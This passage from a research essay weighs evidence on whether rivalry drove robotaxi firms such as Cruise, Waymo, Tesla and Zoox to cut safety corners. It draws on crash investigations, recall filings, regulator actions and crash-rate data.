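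The woman's legs were visible to a side camera throughout, and the system briefly detected them but did not recognise a person. The car stopped because of the wheel mismatch, which the system treated as a fault in the car. Vogt reportedly said the next day that it was good the car had stopped after 20 feet, since it could have continued for up to 100 feet while looking for a safe place to pull over.

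This sequence shows poor design, but it does not show a decision to compromise safety. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that pulling out of traffic was meant to make the car safer. The former employee's complaint about objects close to the ground sounds similar, but Exponent described a blocked view and a misjudged impact, which may have been a different weakness.

Exponent's analysis also has limits. Cruise supplied the data, and Stanford CIS (2024) criticised the heavy redactions and noted that Exponent is known for working with defendants. Neither Exponent nor Quinn Emanuel mentioned competition with Waymo, but because neither examined Cruise's wider approach to safety, this is only weak evidence that competition did not influence the company's expansion.

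### The decision to keep driving

The better evidence that Cruise cut a corner on safety comes from the following day, when engineers and safety staff asked whether the company should ground its fleet until they had a quick fix to help the cars detect people very close to them or underneath. Vogt and Gil West, the chief operating officer, decided that the data did not justify grounding the fleet, given the cars' overall record. According to Quinn Emanuel, Vogt called the crash an "edge case", meaning an extremely rare event.

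Their argument had some merit. Cruise counted this as its first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles. If the true rate was one injury per five million miles and the fleet drove 200,000 miles a week, there was about an 11% chance of another pedestrian injury in the three weeks before the DMV intervened. But one crash is too little data to estimate the rate reliably, and Cruise now knew that its cars might drive on with someone trapped underneath. If the former employee was right that Cruise had stopped the fleet over small problems in 2022, the company had become much more willing to keep driving.

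Grounding the fleet would have cost Cruise revenue and probably delayed its expansion. But there is no record of Vogt or West mentioning Waymo or a deadline when they decided to keep the fleet running.

### What Cruise told the public and regulators

Cruise also mishandled the aftermath. At 3:45 a.m. on 3 October, an engineer told colleagues on Slack that the car appeared to have moved with the woman underneath. More than 100 employees attended a 6 a.m. meeting where staff discussed this, and senior leaders discussed it again at 6:45.

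Cruise's leaders decided not to correct what the company had told the press. Its communications staff kept telling reporters into that afternoon that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian". They also kept showing reporters a video that ended at the impact. One employee wrote that the leaders were leaning towards not sharing more "unless we're backed into a corner".

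Cruise gave regulators a fuller but still unclear account. It planned to play them the complete 45-second video and wait for questions. One of Cruise's lawyers called the car's second movement the "biggest issue candidly" while preparing to meet the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. Yet according to the prepared talking points, Cruise had not identified a fault in the car's response. The video kept freezing or blacking out during the meeting, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging.

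Much the same happened at the DMV meeting an hour later, although DMV officials say Cruise never showed them the full video. Quinn Emanuel thinks Cruise probably tried to show it. Two people told the firm's investigators that a Cruise employee had been relieved that the DMV did not notice the dragging. The video played properly only at the last meeting of the day, with San Francisco's transport, police and fire officials. They immediately asked why the car had moved again.

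Cruise sent NHTSA the full video that afternoon, but its written reports of 3 and 10 October left out the dragging. A paralegal was mainly responsible for preparing them. Cruise added the car's second movement in a third report on 3 November, after GM pressed for it.

Quinn Emanuel found no proof that employees meant to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership and coordination, an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and a fixation on showing that the Nissan had caused the crash. It also argued that a company planning to hide the dragging would hardly have sent NHTSA the video the same day. This argument is reasonable, but Cruise and GM were the firm's clients, and Cruise later admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation.

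Cruise's expansion plans gave it a reason to keep quiet about the incident. Its meeting with the DMV's director on 3 October was originally arranged to discuss a larger fleet in San Francisco. On 16 October a DMV official told Cruise that the department wanted to close out the incident before moving on to the company's "ramp up plan". Senior staff also felt "under siege" from the press while trying to expand.

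But this doesn't show that Cruise's position in the race led it to leave out details. Any company with a permit to protect would be tempted to play down a crash like this, and a clear leader would have more business to lose. The silence also didn't help Cruise compete for long, since three weeks later it had lost the permit, partly because of what it had left out.

### Penalties and GM's withdrawal

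On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, citing the danger to pedestrians and Cruise's failure to disclose the car's second movement. Barra had promoted Cruise's expansion plans to investors that same day. Cruise then stopped driverless operations nationwide and recalled the software in 950 cars. Vogt resigned, and Cruise dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

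The fines were small. Cruise offered to pay $112,500 to settle the CPUC's case. In September 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty over its incomplete crash reports. In November 2024 it agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine in the case in which it admitted submitting the false report. The fine was part of a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors hold off on a criminal case as long as the company meets certain conditions.

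These sums total about $2.1 million, less than the $8 million to $12 million that Cruise paid the injured woman and a tiny fraction of the more than $10 billion that GM had put into Cruise. Losing its permit hurt Cruise far more than these payments did, so a company deciding whether to take a safety risk would have had much more reason to fear a suspension than a fine.

Like Uber, Cruise became more careful after its crash, although it was now further behind. Its new chief safety officer, Steve Kenner, could veto any expansion, even one involving cars with human drivers. Cruise returned to the roads in Phoenix in spring 2024 with people at the wheel. By then, GM had cut Cruise's annual budget by $1 billion.

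In December 2024 GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi work, citing an increasingly competitive market and the time and money needed to build the business. This is clearer evidence that rivalry affected a decision than anything from the period of expansion, but the decision was to leave the race. It fits Harris and Vickers' account of trailing competitors becoming discouraged.

### A close rival, but probably not a desperate one

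Before the crash, Cruise was in a stronger position than the popular account of a desperate laggard suggests. It had GM's financial backing, it had been the first company to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco, and it had increased its fleet there from 70 cars to 300 in about eight months. It therefore had a lot to lose by taking a big risk.

The models of close races fit better, but they differ on what to expect from a company in Cruise's position. Measured by paid rides, Cruise was a leader losing its advantage, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model such a leader takes fewer precautions as the gap closes. The timing fits, because Cruise pushed for scale in the year that Waymo won the same permission. But the model also predicts that the close laggard, by this measure Waymo, takes even fewer precautions than the leader.

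Judged by the maturity of its technology, Cruise was a close laggard, as the former employee's remark about Waymo suggests. Stafford and colleagues' model predicts that a close laggard will gamble if it badly wants to win. This case fits Cruise best, because it had a working product and a real chance of winning, and some people there thought Waymo's cars were better.

The evidence that rivalry caused Cruise's decisions is still thin. It is mainly the timing of the expansion and one anonymous remark, which also mentions pressure from GM. The $150 million revenue target could have produced the same push for more cars and longer hours even if Waymo had never come to San Francisco.

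## Waymo's caution and its limits

The popular explanation also depends on Waymo having been careful because it was ahead. Waymo has been in the race since 2009, and its lead has grown and shrunk several times, so comparing its conduct at different times can test this claim. If the lead made Waymo careful, the company should have taken more risks whenever rivals came close.

### The product Google gave up

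Around 2012, before it planned to remove the driver, Google was working on a system that would drive on highways while a person stayed ready to take over. John Krafcik, who became the project's chief executive in 2015, later said the company had seen this as a quick way to get to market, as Dave (2017) reported in *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel*.

Google asked employees from outside the team to try the system on the freeway part of their commute. The employees promised to pay attention the whole time and knew that cameras were filming them. Waymo's *Why we're aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015) describes one man who turned around at 65 mph to look for his laptop on the back seat. Others put on makeup or fiddled with their phones, and one fell asleep. According to Krafcik, a couple of days after that person fell asleep, the company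 decided to work only on cars that never need a human driver.

Waymo's stated reason was that people take too long to regain control. It cited one study in which drivers needed five to eight seconds to do so safely, and another in which some took up to 17. At 65 mph, a car covers roughly 480 to 760 feet in five to eight seconds and 1,600 feet in 17. Better software would not have solved the problem, because people trust a better system more. Krafcik made this argument at a motor show in 2019, according to Business Insider. Waymo also wanted to carry people who can't drive, so safety was not its only reason.

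Google's lead probably made this decision easier. Uber had not yet entered the race, and no one else was close to offering a driverless taxi. But Google had the same lead when it was planning to sell the system, and it changed its mind because its managers had watched the videos.

They had also been arguing about the question for some time. According to a Bloomberg Businessweek article quoted in Gruber (2017), Chris Urmson, who went on to lead the project, wanted full autonomy and thought that gradual improvements to ordinary cars might make them less safe. Anthony Levandowski, who later founded Otto, wanted Google to sell kits for converting existing cars. Urmson won. A company with the same lead might have sold the kits if Levandowski had been in charge.

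Waymo published its account of the trial in October 2015, two years before Uber left one employee alone in each test car. Unlike the commuters in Google's trial, Uber's drivers were paid to watch the road, but the warning that people stop paying attention was already public.

### The early years

If a big lead makes a company careful, Google should have been most careful at the start, when it had hardly any competition. Alex Davies, who wrote a history of self-driving cars, told Streetsblog USA (2021) that "no one really mentioned street safety much" when Google's project began in 2009. He said the main attraction was the money in transportation. His account is evidence about motives, though, and people who rarely talk about safety may still test carefully.

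According to court evidence reported by The Verge, Levandowski argued while at Google that the cars didn't need backup systems for steering and braking, wanted 1,000 cars "asap", and blamed the team's slow pace on "risk aversion and lack of urgency". Krafcik testified in Waymo's lawsuit against Uber that he and Levandowski "had different points of view on safety". It suited Waymo to present Levandowski as reckless in that case, but Levandowski's own words support the description.

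Levandowski wanted to move faster both at Google, the leader, and later at Uber, which trailed it. Urmson and Krafcik overruled him at Google, and his own engineers at Uber resisted his plan to remove the safety drivers. His appetite for risk doesn't seem to have depended on his employer's place in the race. This is only one man's case, but it suggests that who held power inside each company also mattered.

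### Fear of losing the lead

By 2015 Google's managers no longer felt secure. That February, Urmson wrote to the company's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin: "we have stopped playing to win and instead are now playing to minimize downside". He was worried about Uber, according to Transport Topics' *Google Emails Show Internal Concern Over Losing Driverless Lead*.

Urmson seems to be complaining about the kind of behaviour that Chen and colleagues found among leading fund managers, who took less risk to protect their position. But he may not have been talking about the risk of crashes. His only specific grievance in the published parts of his email is that Uber was recruiting people Google had not let him hire. Uber's lawyers, who put the emails before the court, also had reason to choose ones that made Google look slow.

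The worry continued after Urmson's email. In January 2016 Levandowski told Page that Google was "losing our tech advantage fast", and left the company 18 days later. When Uber's purchase of Otto became public in August, Dmitri Dolgov, another senior manager, warned that more staff might leave because rivals could offer better financial prospects.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model with public information, the leader drops precautions as its lead shrinks. Waymo doesn't seem to have done so. In October 2017 it was still running only a small pilot around Phoenix, on roads it had mapped well and tested extensively. Krafcik would not give a date for expanding it. In a report that month, Waymo ruled out any system that relied on passengers to take over.

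The evidence for Waymo's restraint is weaker than it looks, because nobody has examined its decisions from those years as thoroughly as investigators and reporters examined Uber's after the Tempe death. If a Waymo manager had cut testing short in 2016, there might be no public record of it.

### Five years between a ride and a service

In 2015 Google carried a passenger in a car with no driver controls and no emergency stop button. *The Driverless Car Moonshot Is Over* (Leaf and Dunn, 2020) reports that Krafcik later called that ride the real moon landing of driverless cars. Waymo did not open a driverless service to the general public until October 2020.

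The five-year gap could mean that Waymo held back a working product, or that it needed the time to make its cars good enough. A single successful ride is little evidence that the product was ready. If a system makes a serious mistake once every 10,000 miles, a ten-mile demonstration would go well 99.9% of the time, but a fleet driving 20,000 miles a week would make two serious mistakes a week on average.

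Waymo may have been cautious even if it needed more time, since a less careful company might have launched anyway. Some of Cruise's staff thought Cruise did that in 2022. But clear evidence of restraint would be a case in which Waymo's managers waited even though its engineers believed the cars were ready, and no such case is public. In October 2020, the same month it opened the service, Waymo published a description of how it decides that its software is ready, so outsiders could not have used it to judge the wait at the time.

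Waymo's slow entry into other places has several possible causes too. In San Francisco, it had to wait for California's permission to charge for driverless rides. Its cars carry many more sensors than Tesla's, which makes each additional car more expensive. Google employees tried the system on freeways in 2012, but Waymo didn't offer the public driverless freeway rides until November 2025. Safety concerns, cost or technical difficulty could each explain the delay.

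Waymo trailed Cruise in paid driverless service in San Francisco for the fourteen months up to August 2023. If falling behind makes a company reckless, Waymo should have taken more risks during that period, but no known decision shows that it did. Its managers may not have felt behind, though, since they already had a driverless service in Phoenix.

### The school-bus fault

Waymo's conduct in 2025 and 2026 is a better test, because the company was expanding quickly, rivals were launching services, and its recall filings give dates for its decisions. American drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars began driving past stopped buses.

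Waymo explained the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with NHTSA, the federal regulator. Its cars already had a feature for getting out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A software update released on 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After the update, the software sometimes treated a Waymo that had stopped for a school bus as an obstruction, so the Waymo drove on while children might still be crossing.

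Waymo's own monitoring picked up the first known case of one of its cars passing a stopped school bus, on 22 September. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October in response to media reports, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). The case that prompted it was in Atlanta, where a Waymo car went around a bus letting children off. The regulator thought similar incidents were highly likely given how fast Waymo was growing, according to CBT News' *Waymo faces NHTSA probe after passing stopped school bus*.

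On 30 October, Waymo's Field Safety Committee decided to send out a fix before the next regular software release. The company installed it across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions. On 2 December, its Safety Board decided to conduct a formal recall of 3,067 vehicles.

Waymo moved fairly quickly once its engineers found the cause. But eight weeks passed between the first known case and the end of the installation, and the cars kept driving during school hours throughout.

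### Waymo's refusal to pause in Austin

In a memo of 20 November, the Austin school district's lawyer demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. He pointed out that five violations had happened after Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November about its cars illegally passing school buses. Waymo "disagreed" with the demand, according to a district official quoted in the School Transportation News article *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

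On 24 November Tanya Topka, who runs NHTSA's defects office, emailed Waymo to ask whether it had stopped driving at those times or planned to, and whether it would file a recall. Waymo announced the recall on 5 December but still refused to suspend service because it believed its recent fixes were enough, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Its press statement, quoted in Bloomberg's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025), also stressed how rarely its cars injured pedestrians.

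Waymo's position was defensible in November. The five violations might have involved cars that had not yet received the fix, since Waymo didn't finish installing it until the 17th. But School Transportation News reports that the district's count rose from 19 at the time of its memo to 24 by mid-January, and that the district again asked for a pause. Five more violations in about eight weeks, including the winter holiday, are too few to show whether the fix had reduced the rate, but they show that it had not solved the problem.

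One of the later violations had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus in Austin. It prompted a remote worker in Michigan to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) notes that five other vehicles also passed the bus.

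Those five vehicles support part of Waymo's reasoning. Before Waymo decided on the recall, its Safety Board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. If a pause sends Waymo's passengers into cars whose drivers also pass buses illegally, children may be no safer. But Waymo can park its whole fleet at certain hours until it fixes a fault, and nobody can do that with human drivers.

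Waymo's refusal to pause is the most likely case of the company cutting corners on safety. The precaution was known and available, but it would have meant fewer rides at busy times of day. Managers at Cruise, the trailing company, used a similar argument in October 2023, when they kept their fleet running because of its good overall record. Their decision was worse, because Cruise had just injured someone and had no fix in place.

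Rivalry may have contributed to Waymo's refusal to pause. Tesla had launched its service in Austin five months earlier, and a pause would have left the busiest hours to a competitor. But Tesla's service had started very small, so it was hardly a serious threat by November. No published document connects the refusal with Tesla, and a company without rivals would also have lost money by pausing.

### After the fix

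On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to review whether the company's fix for school-bus incidents was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified took place after Waymo said the fix was complete. Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), which also reports that NHTSA is keeping the total number of incidents confidential.

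The fix may still have made a substantial difference. The installation ended only eight weeks after the first known case, and about 35 more school weeks passed before the query. If NHTSA's count covers that whole period, the weekly number of incidents could have fallen by two-thirds and most would still have come after the fix. Waymo's fleet also grew during that time. Without the total number of incidents or the number of school buses the cars met, outsiders can't calculate the rate.

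A more serious case led to a separate investigation. On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica during morning drop-off. According to Waymo's report to the regulator, summarised in NHTSA (2026), the child had run out from behind a double-parked SUV and had minor injuries. The crash alone doesn't show that Waymo cut corners on safety. That would depend on whether the company had considered making its cars drive more slowly around schools at such times and decided against it.

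### Floods and freeways

Waymo was quicker to restrict its cars in spring 2026. On 20 April, an empty car detected floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down, but still drove into the water. The same day, Waymo stopped its cars from driving when and where they were likely to encounter flooded roads with higher speed limits. It described these restrictions as an interim remedy in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) because it had not yet developed a permanent one.

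The freeway problem took longer to control. On 11 and 19 April, six cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing freeway ramps and entered construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learned of closures and responded to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo said the software may have put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards or failed to recognise the construction zone.

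Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, this time until it had found and dealt with the root causes. NHTSA's letter of 17 June, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), confirms that the restriction was still in force while Waymo worked on the software. *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* (Curry, 2026) reports that passengers had to take other routes in the meantime. Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June, after 37 days.

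| | School buses | Flooded roads | Freeway construction zones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles recalled | 3,067 | 3,791 | 3,871 |
| First event in the filing | 22 September 2025 | 20 April 2026 | 11 April 2026 |
| Limits on driving before a software fix | None reported | Same day | From the start of the review on 20 April; again on 19 May |
| Software fix | 5–17 November 2025 | Still in development when Waymo filed | 16–29 June 2026 |
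| Later developments | Further violations; federal query in November 2026 | None reported | California freeway ban in November 2026 |

These decisions do not fit the idea that pressure from rivals made Waymo less careful. Waymo refused to pause in November 2025 but restricted its own service in spring 2026, when Tesla was a stronger competitor because it had begun to remove the monitors from its cars. Waymo may have learned from the dispute over school buses, or wanted to avoid another dispute with the regulator.

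Another possible reason is the number of rides Waymo would have lost. Avoiding flooded roads affects few trips, and a passenger who can't take the freeway can usually still get a slower ride. But a pause in Austin would have stopped all rides for more than eight hours a day. Waymo may have been willing to take precautions only when it would lose fairly few rides, which would also explain why it looked so careful in the years when it had few passengers.

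In hindsight, Waymo also returned to the freeways too early. Its first changes mainly addressed closures planned in advance, and within a month its cars had entered construction zones in another way. California's freeway ban in November showed that the June software had not ended the problem either. Waymo might have hurried back to protect its growth, or it might have tested each fix properly and missed another version of a difficult problem.

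### Pressure or more driving

A growing fleet will reveal faults even if the company is as careful as ever. Suppose a fault appears once in every ten million miles. A company driving 100,000 miles a week would encounter it about once every two years. Waymo averaged 3.9 million driverless miles a week in spring 2026, so it would encounter the same fault roughly every two and a half weeks.

The floods and construction zones fit this explanation fairly well. The recalls cover software going back to March 2022, and the filings do not list a recent update as the cause. For construction zones, Waymo had only recently started driving the public on freeways. The company could still have taken a safety shortcut if its engineers knew, before it opened the freeways, that the cars handled closed lanes badly. The filings don't cover what the engineers knew then.

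Waymo found that the rate of school-bus incidents had risen and traced the increase to a single update, so more driving cannot explain how the problem began. Any software company can introduce a fault by accident, but stopped school buses are predictable, and Waymo could have tested for them before releasing the update. The test records for the August 2025 release would help show whether Waymo cut a corner. It did if it skipped those tests to meet a deadline or released the update despite a warning. If the cars passed a reasonable set of school-bus tests, this was an ordinary fault.

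The remote worker's mistake raises a similar question about staffing. If each worker had to supervise more cars as the fleet grew, or had less time to answer, Waymo weakened a precaution to save money. If workloads and training stayed the same, the wrong answer was more likely an individual error.

Even proof that Waymo had cut corners on safety wouldn't show that competitors caused it, because Waymo also had its own growth target to meet, as Cruise did in 2023. Researchers would need to know whether Waymo shortened its testing or loosened its release standards after a rival launched, and whether managers mentioned that rival when deciding to do so. NHTSA's query may establish why the later school-bus incidents happened, but its stated purpose doesn't include finding out why Waymo chose to keep driving.

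## Tesla, Zoox, Aurora and Argo AI as further tests

People remember Uber and Cruise as reckless laggards because both had famous crashes. Choosing cases by their crashes can make trailing companies look more reckless even if their position in the race has no effect. If one leader and eight laggards each had a 20% chance of a crash that ended the programme, there would be about a 40% chance that the leader avoided one and at least two laggards did not, which is roughly what happened. A fairer test is to start with companies that were behind at some date and examine what each did next, whether or not anything went wrong.

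### Tesla's launch in Austin

Waymo opened its service in Austin in March 2025 and expanded the service area as it gathered data, according to *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026). Tesla launched there three months later. By October 2026 Tesla had caught up in Austin, but Lambert notes that Waymo's Phoenix, Bay Area and Los Angeles markets each logged more driverless miles a week than Tesla's whole network. Tesla's growth plans also depend heavily on robotaxis. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a laggard with workable technology and a strong desire to win is most likely to gamble.

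Tesla doesn't appear to have gambled on safety to meet its launch date. In January 2025 Elon Musk told investors that Tesla's cars would be carrying paying passengers in Austin that June with nobody else inside. Tesla kept the date but broke the promise of no staff on board by putting an employee in the passenger seat of every car as a precaution. This was weaker protection than a safety driver, because the employee could tell the car to stop but couldn't easily steer it. Having the employee in the passenger seat instead of the driver's seat also brought the cars under a federal order on automated driving, as ArenaEV's *New data reveals how often Tesla's Robotaxis hit trouble* explains, so Tesla had to report more of its crashes.

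Tesla began removing the monitors on 22 January 2026, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (2026) in Motorhead, a newsletter critical of the company. Tesla had reported 14 crashes in Austin by about that time, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026), and EVXL's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Crash Every 57,000 Miles* (2026) estimates that the cars had driven 800,000 miles. Waymo had driven about 3.5 million miles, a little over four times as far, when it began running cars with nobody at the wheel in autumn 2017.

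But Tesla also had experience from the supervised version of its software, which steers and brakes while the owner watches the road. Axios counted 1.1 million subscribers to it. Tesla can learn from their driving where the software makes mistakes, but it learns less about what would happen if nobody were there to correct them.

Tesla also removed the monitors more slowly than Musk's announcement suggested. Weeks later, Electrek reported that only one car at a time was running without a monitor, in a small part of the Austin service area. Most of the driverless mileage came after July.

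Without knowing what standard the cars had to meet, nobody outside Tesla can judge whether it skipped necessary testing before removing the monitors. Tesla's gradual start suggests it had some doubts and acted on them.

Tesla's Austin cars used to stop at 11 p.m., but the company now offers rides around the clock in every city it serves, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). Loynds thinks the curfew made sense for cars that depend on cameras. Whether Tesla cut a corner by lifting it depends on whether the company first checked that the cars drove well enough in the dark.

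### Cameras and nothing else

Tesla's robotaxis have no lidar or radar. Ashok Elluswamy, who runs the company's AI software, argues that its record proves the "so-called experts" wrong and that cameras alone can provide "safe, comfortable and affordable autonomy" (Fox Business, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*, 2026).

Tesla's decision to leave out lidar could count as cutting a corner on safety, because it saves money and may remove a useful backup. But pressure from Waymo in 2025 can't explain the decision, since Musk was already dismissing lidar publicly in 2019, six years before Tesla had a robotaxi service. He also seems to have believed what he was saying.

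Tesla's choice to rely on cameras fits Cabral's model of laggards and long shots better than it fits a model of safety. If cameras are enough, Tesla can build cheaper cars than Waymo and expand faster. If they aren't, it may have to redesign its fleet. That is a large commercial risk. Whether it also endangers other people depends on how carefully Tesla tests the cars.

Musk has reasons to hurry that don't depend on Waymo. His pay package includes a target of one million robotaxis in operation, according to Kothari, and Tesla had about 1,300 in December 2026. Shareholders approved the package about eleven weeks before Tesla removed the first monitors. Musk clearly enjoys the contest with Waymo, but no published document shows that he or anyone else at Tesla dropped a precaution because of it.

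### What Tesla discloses

For most of its first year, Tesla gave the public very little information about its crashes. Companies must report crashes to NHTSA but may ask it to withhold confidential details. Fortune (2026) reported that Tesla used this rule to keep every description of what had happened from the public. EVXL reported that Waymo, Zoox, Aurora and Nuro all published theirs. Tesla also took five months to update its report on a July 2025 crash to say that it had caused minor injuries and a hospital visit.

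Tesla's disclosure has since improved. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* reproduces a readable account of a September 2026 incident in Dallas, in which a car hit a pothole at about 29 mph and a passenger reported seeking medical care. Tesla also publishes its robotaxi mileage weekly, so its figures appear much sooner than Waymo's. But its records on its driver-assistance software still had redactions in November, according to Hill and Parkinson's *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (2026).

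Rivalry may have encouraged Tesla to release more safety data. In autumn 2025 Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, called on other companies to release more of theirs, and a few weeks later Tesla published its most detailed figures yet (O'Kane, 2025, *Tesla releases detailed safety report after Waymo co-CEO called for more data*). But those figures covered customers' cars with a driver at the wheel, so they can't show how safe Tesla's driverless taxis are.

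In July 2026 Elluswamy told investors that the robotaxis had driven 380,000 miles without a monitor and had "zero notable incidents". He said any incidents involved other road users hitting stationary Teslas. Motorhead counts about nine driverless crashes from May to July. Both accounts can be right if all nine crashes were minor, but Elluswamy didn't define "notable".

Some later crashes are harder to blame on other drivers. Motorhead found five crashes that happened while a Tesla employee had taken over the car and was driving it remotely. Three of these came after Tesla began removing monitors. In four of the five, the car had already stopped or couldn't continue by itself. None of the more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox describes an employee driving remotely.

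Loynds points out that every remote takeover in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision. That would be true of any company's crash reports, because they leave out takeovers that went well. To judge whether remote driving is dangerous, researchers would need to know how often Tesla's staff take over remotely.

### Zoox, a small fleet with several recalls

Zoox was much further behind Waymo than Tesla was. Amazon bought Zoox, which builds a vehicle with no steering wheel or pedals, for $1.3 billion in 2020. Zoox didn't open its service to the public until September 2025, in Las Vegas. By July 2026 it had 105 vehicles, while Waymo had nearly 4,000.

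Zoox had Amazon's money and could have tried to catch up by building a large fleet quickly. It kept the fleet small, partly because of regulation. Federal standards assume that a car has manual controls, and Zoox's vehicle has none, so the company needed special permission to carry the public in it.

Zoox had earlier tried to do without that permission by certifying that the vehicle already met the standards. NHTSA opened an investigation into the certification in 2023 and closed it in August 2025, when it gave Zoox an exemption for demonstration rides. This is the best evidence that Zoox tried to skip a safety check. But the dispute was about whether the rules applied, and it doesn't show that Zoox ignored a known danger.

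Zoox has also had several recalls. One, in May 2025, followed a crash in Las Vegas (*Amazon's robotaxi unit Zoox agrees to software recall after self-driving Las Vegas crash*, Reuters, listed in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, 2025). After the crash, Zoox stopped its driverless cars until it had reviewed the problem and updated the software. Cruise had refused to take the same precaution in 2023, and Waymo refused a narrower version in Austin six months after Zoox's recall.

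Other recalls in 2025 concerned cars that crossed lane markings or wrongly predicted where other road users were going, according to IT之家's *感知系统缺陷导致车辆冲进火场，亚马逊召回105辆Zoox无人出租车* (2026), a Chinese summary of a CNBC report. In June 2026 an empty Zoox vehicle in Las Vegas drove through thick smoke into a fire scene that emergency crews had not yet closed off. It braked hard while trying to turn away, and nobody was hurt. Zoox then recalled its entire fleet, as Barmann (2026) reported in *Zoox Recalls Autonomous Taxis After One Drives Into Active Smoke and Fire*, and all 105 vehicles received new software, according to Ubergizmo's *Amazon’s Zoox Recalls Entire Robotaxi Fleet to Fix Smoke Detection Flaw* (2026).

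Zoox's four or more recalls in two years are a lot for such a small fleet, but they are a poor guide to how careful it is, because recalls result partly from companies looking for faults and reporting them. Zoox's pause in 2025 is better evidence of restraint.

Another small company, Avride, shows that keeping a monitor in the driver's seat doesn't guarantee a good safety record. NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2026 after 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin, all with a monitor in place, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*. The regulator thought the cars might be driving with "inappropriate assertiveness and insufficient competence". Avride replied that its crashes per mile were falling, and it recalled 223 vehicles in August.

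### Three companies that waited or left

Argo AI, which Ford and Volkswagen backed, was behind both Waymo and Cruise in 2022. That May, it removed the safety drivers from some of its cars in Miami and Austin, with employees as passengers. Argo could have rushed to open that service to the public to attract new investors, but Ford and Volkswagen closed the company in October.

Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, said that profitable self-driving cars at scale were "a long way off". Ford wrote off $2.7 billion and moved its money into driver assistance. Argo had failed to find new investors, so its managers may have had little choice. They might have taken more safety risks with another year's funding.

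Motional, a joint venture between Hyundai and the car-parts company Aptiv, came to a similar point in 2024. It was giving rides in Las Vegas with safety drivers on board, and had already missed its target of opening a driverless service in 2023, when Aptiv stopped funding it. In May, Motional paused its rides, cut about 40% of its staff and put off the driverless launch until 2026, rather than taking the safety drivers out to show investors progress. It said it wanted to concentrate on the underlying technology.

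Hyundai made it easier for Motional to wait by putting in nearly $1 billion at about the same time. Motional survived, and InsideEVs' *Who's Winning The Robotaxi Race?* (2026) lists it among the companies with deals to put cars on Uber's app. Waiting kept alive its chance of winning later, an option that the simplest accounts of desperate laggards leave out.

Aurora had no driverless service when it bought Uber's self-driving unit in December 2020, two months after Waymo opened one to the public. Aurora could have rushed to launch robotaxis, because Uber invested $400 million in it as part of the deal and had millions of customers. It chose to launch trucks first, arguing that freight was a larger market with better economics. It then postponed its driverless launch more than once, most recently from the end of 2024 to April 2025, to finish its safety checks.

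Aurora still took on risk after leaving the robotaxi race, because a loaded truck at highway speed can do far more damage than a taxi. It began running trucks without a driver between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025. Within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat, but only because the truck's manufacturer asked it to, and it maintained that the truck didn't need one.

Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, was Levandowski's opponent at Google. He seems to have stayed patient after moving from the leader to a trailing company, just as Levandowski stayed impatient, but two people are a very small sample.

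Argo, Motional and Aurora broadly fit the models in which companies far behind give up or wait. The evidence that they were careful before giving up or waiting is weaker, because nobody has examined their decisions, or Waymo's, as thoroughly as Uber's.

### Crash rates and what they can't show

A crash rate can't reveal whether a company cut a corner, but a company that repeatedly cut them ought to end up with more crashes. Waymo has by far the best data. Over 271.3 million driverless miles to June 2026, Waymo reports the following rates, beside its estimates for human drivers in the same areas:

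| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 |

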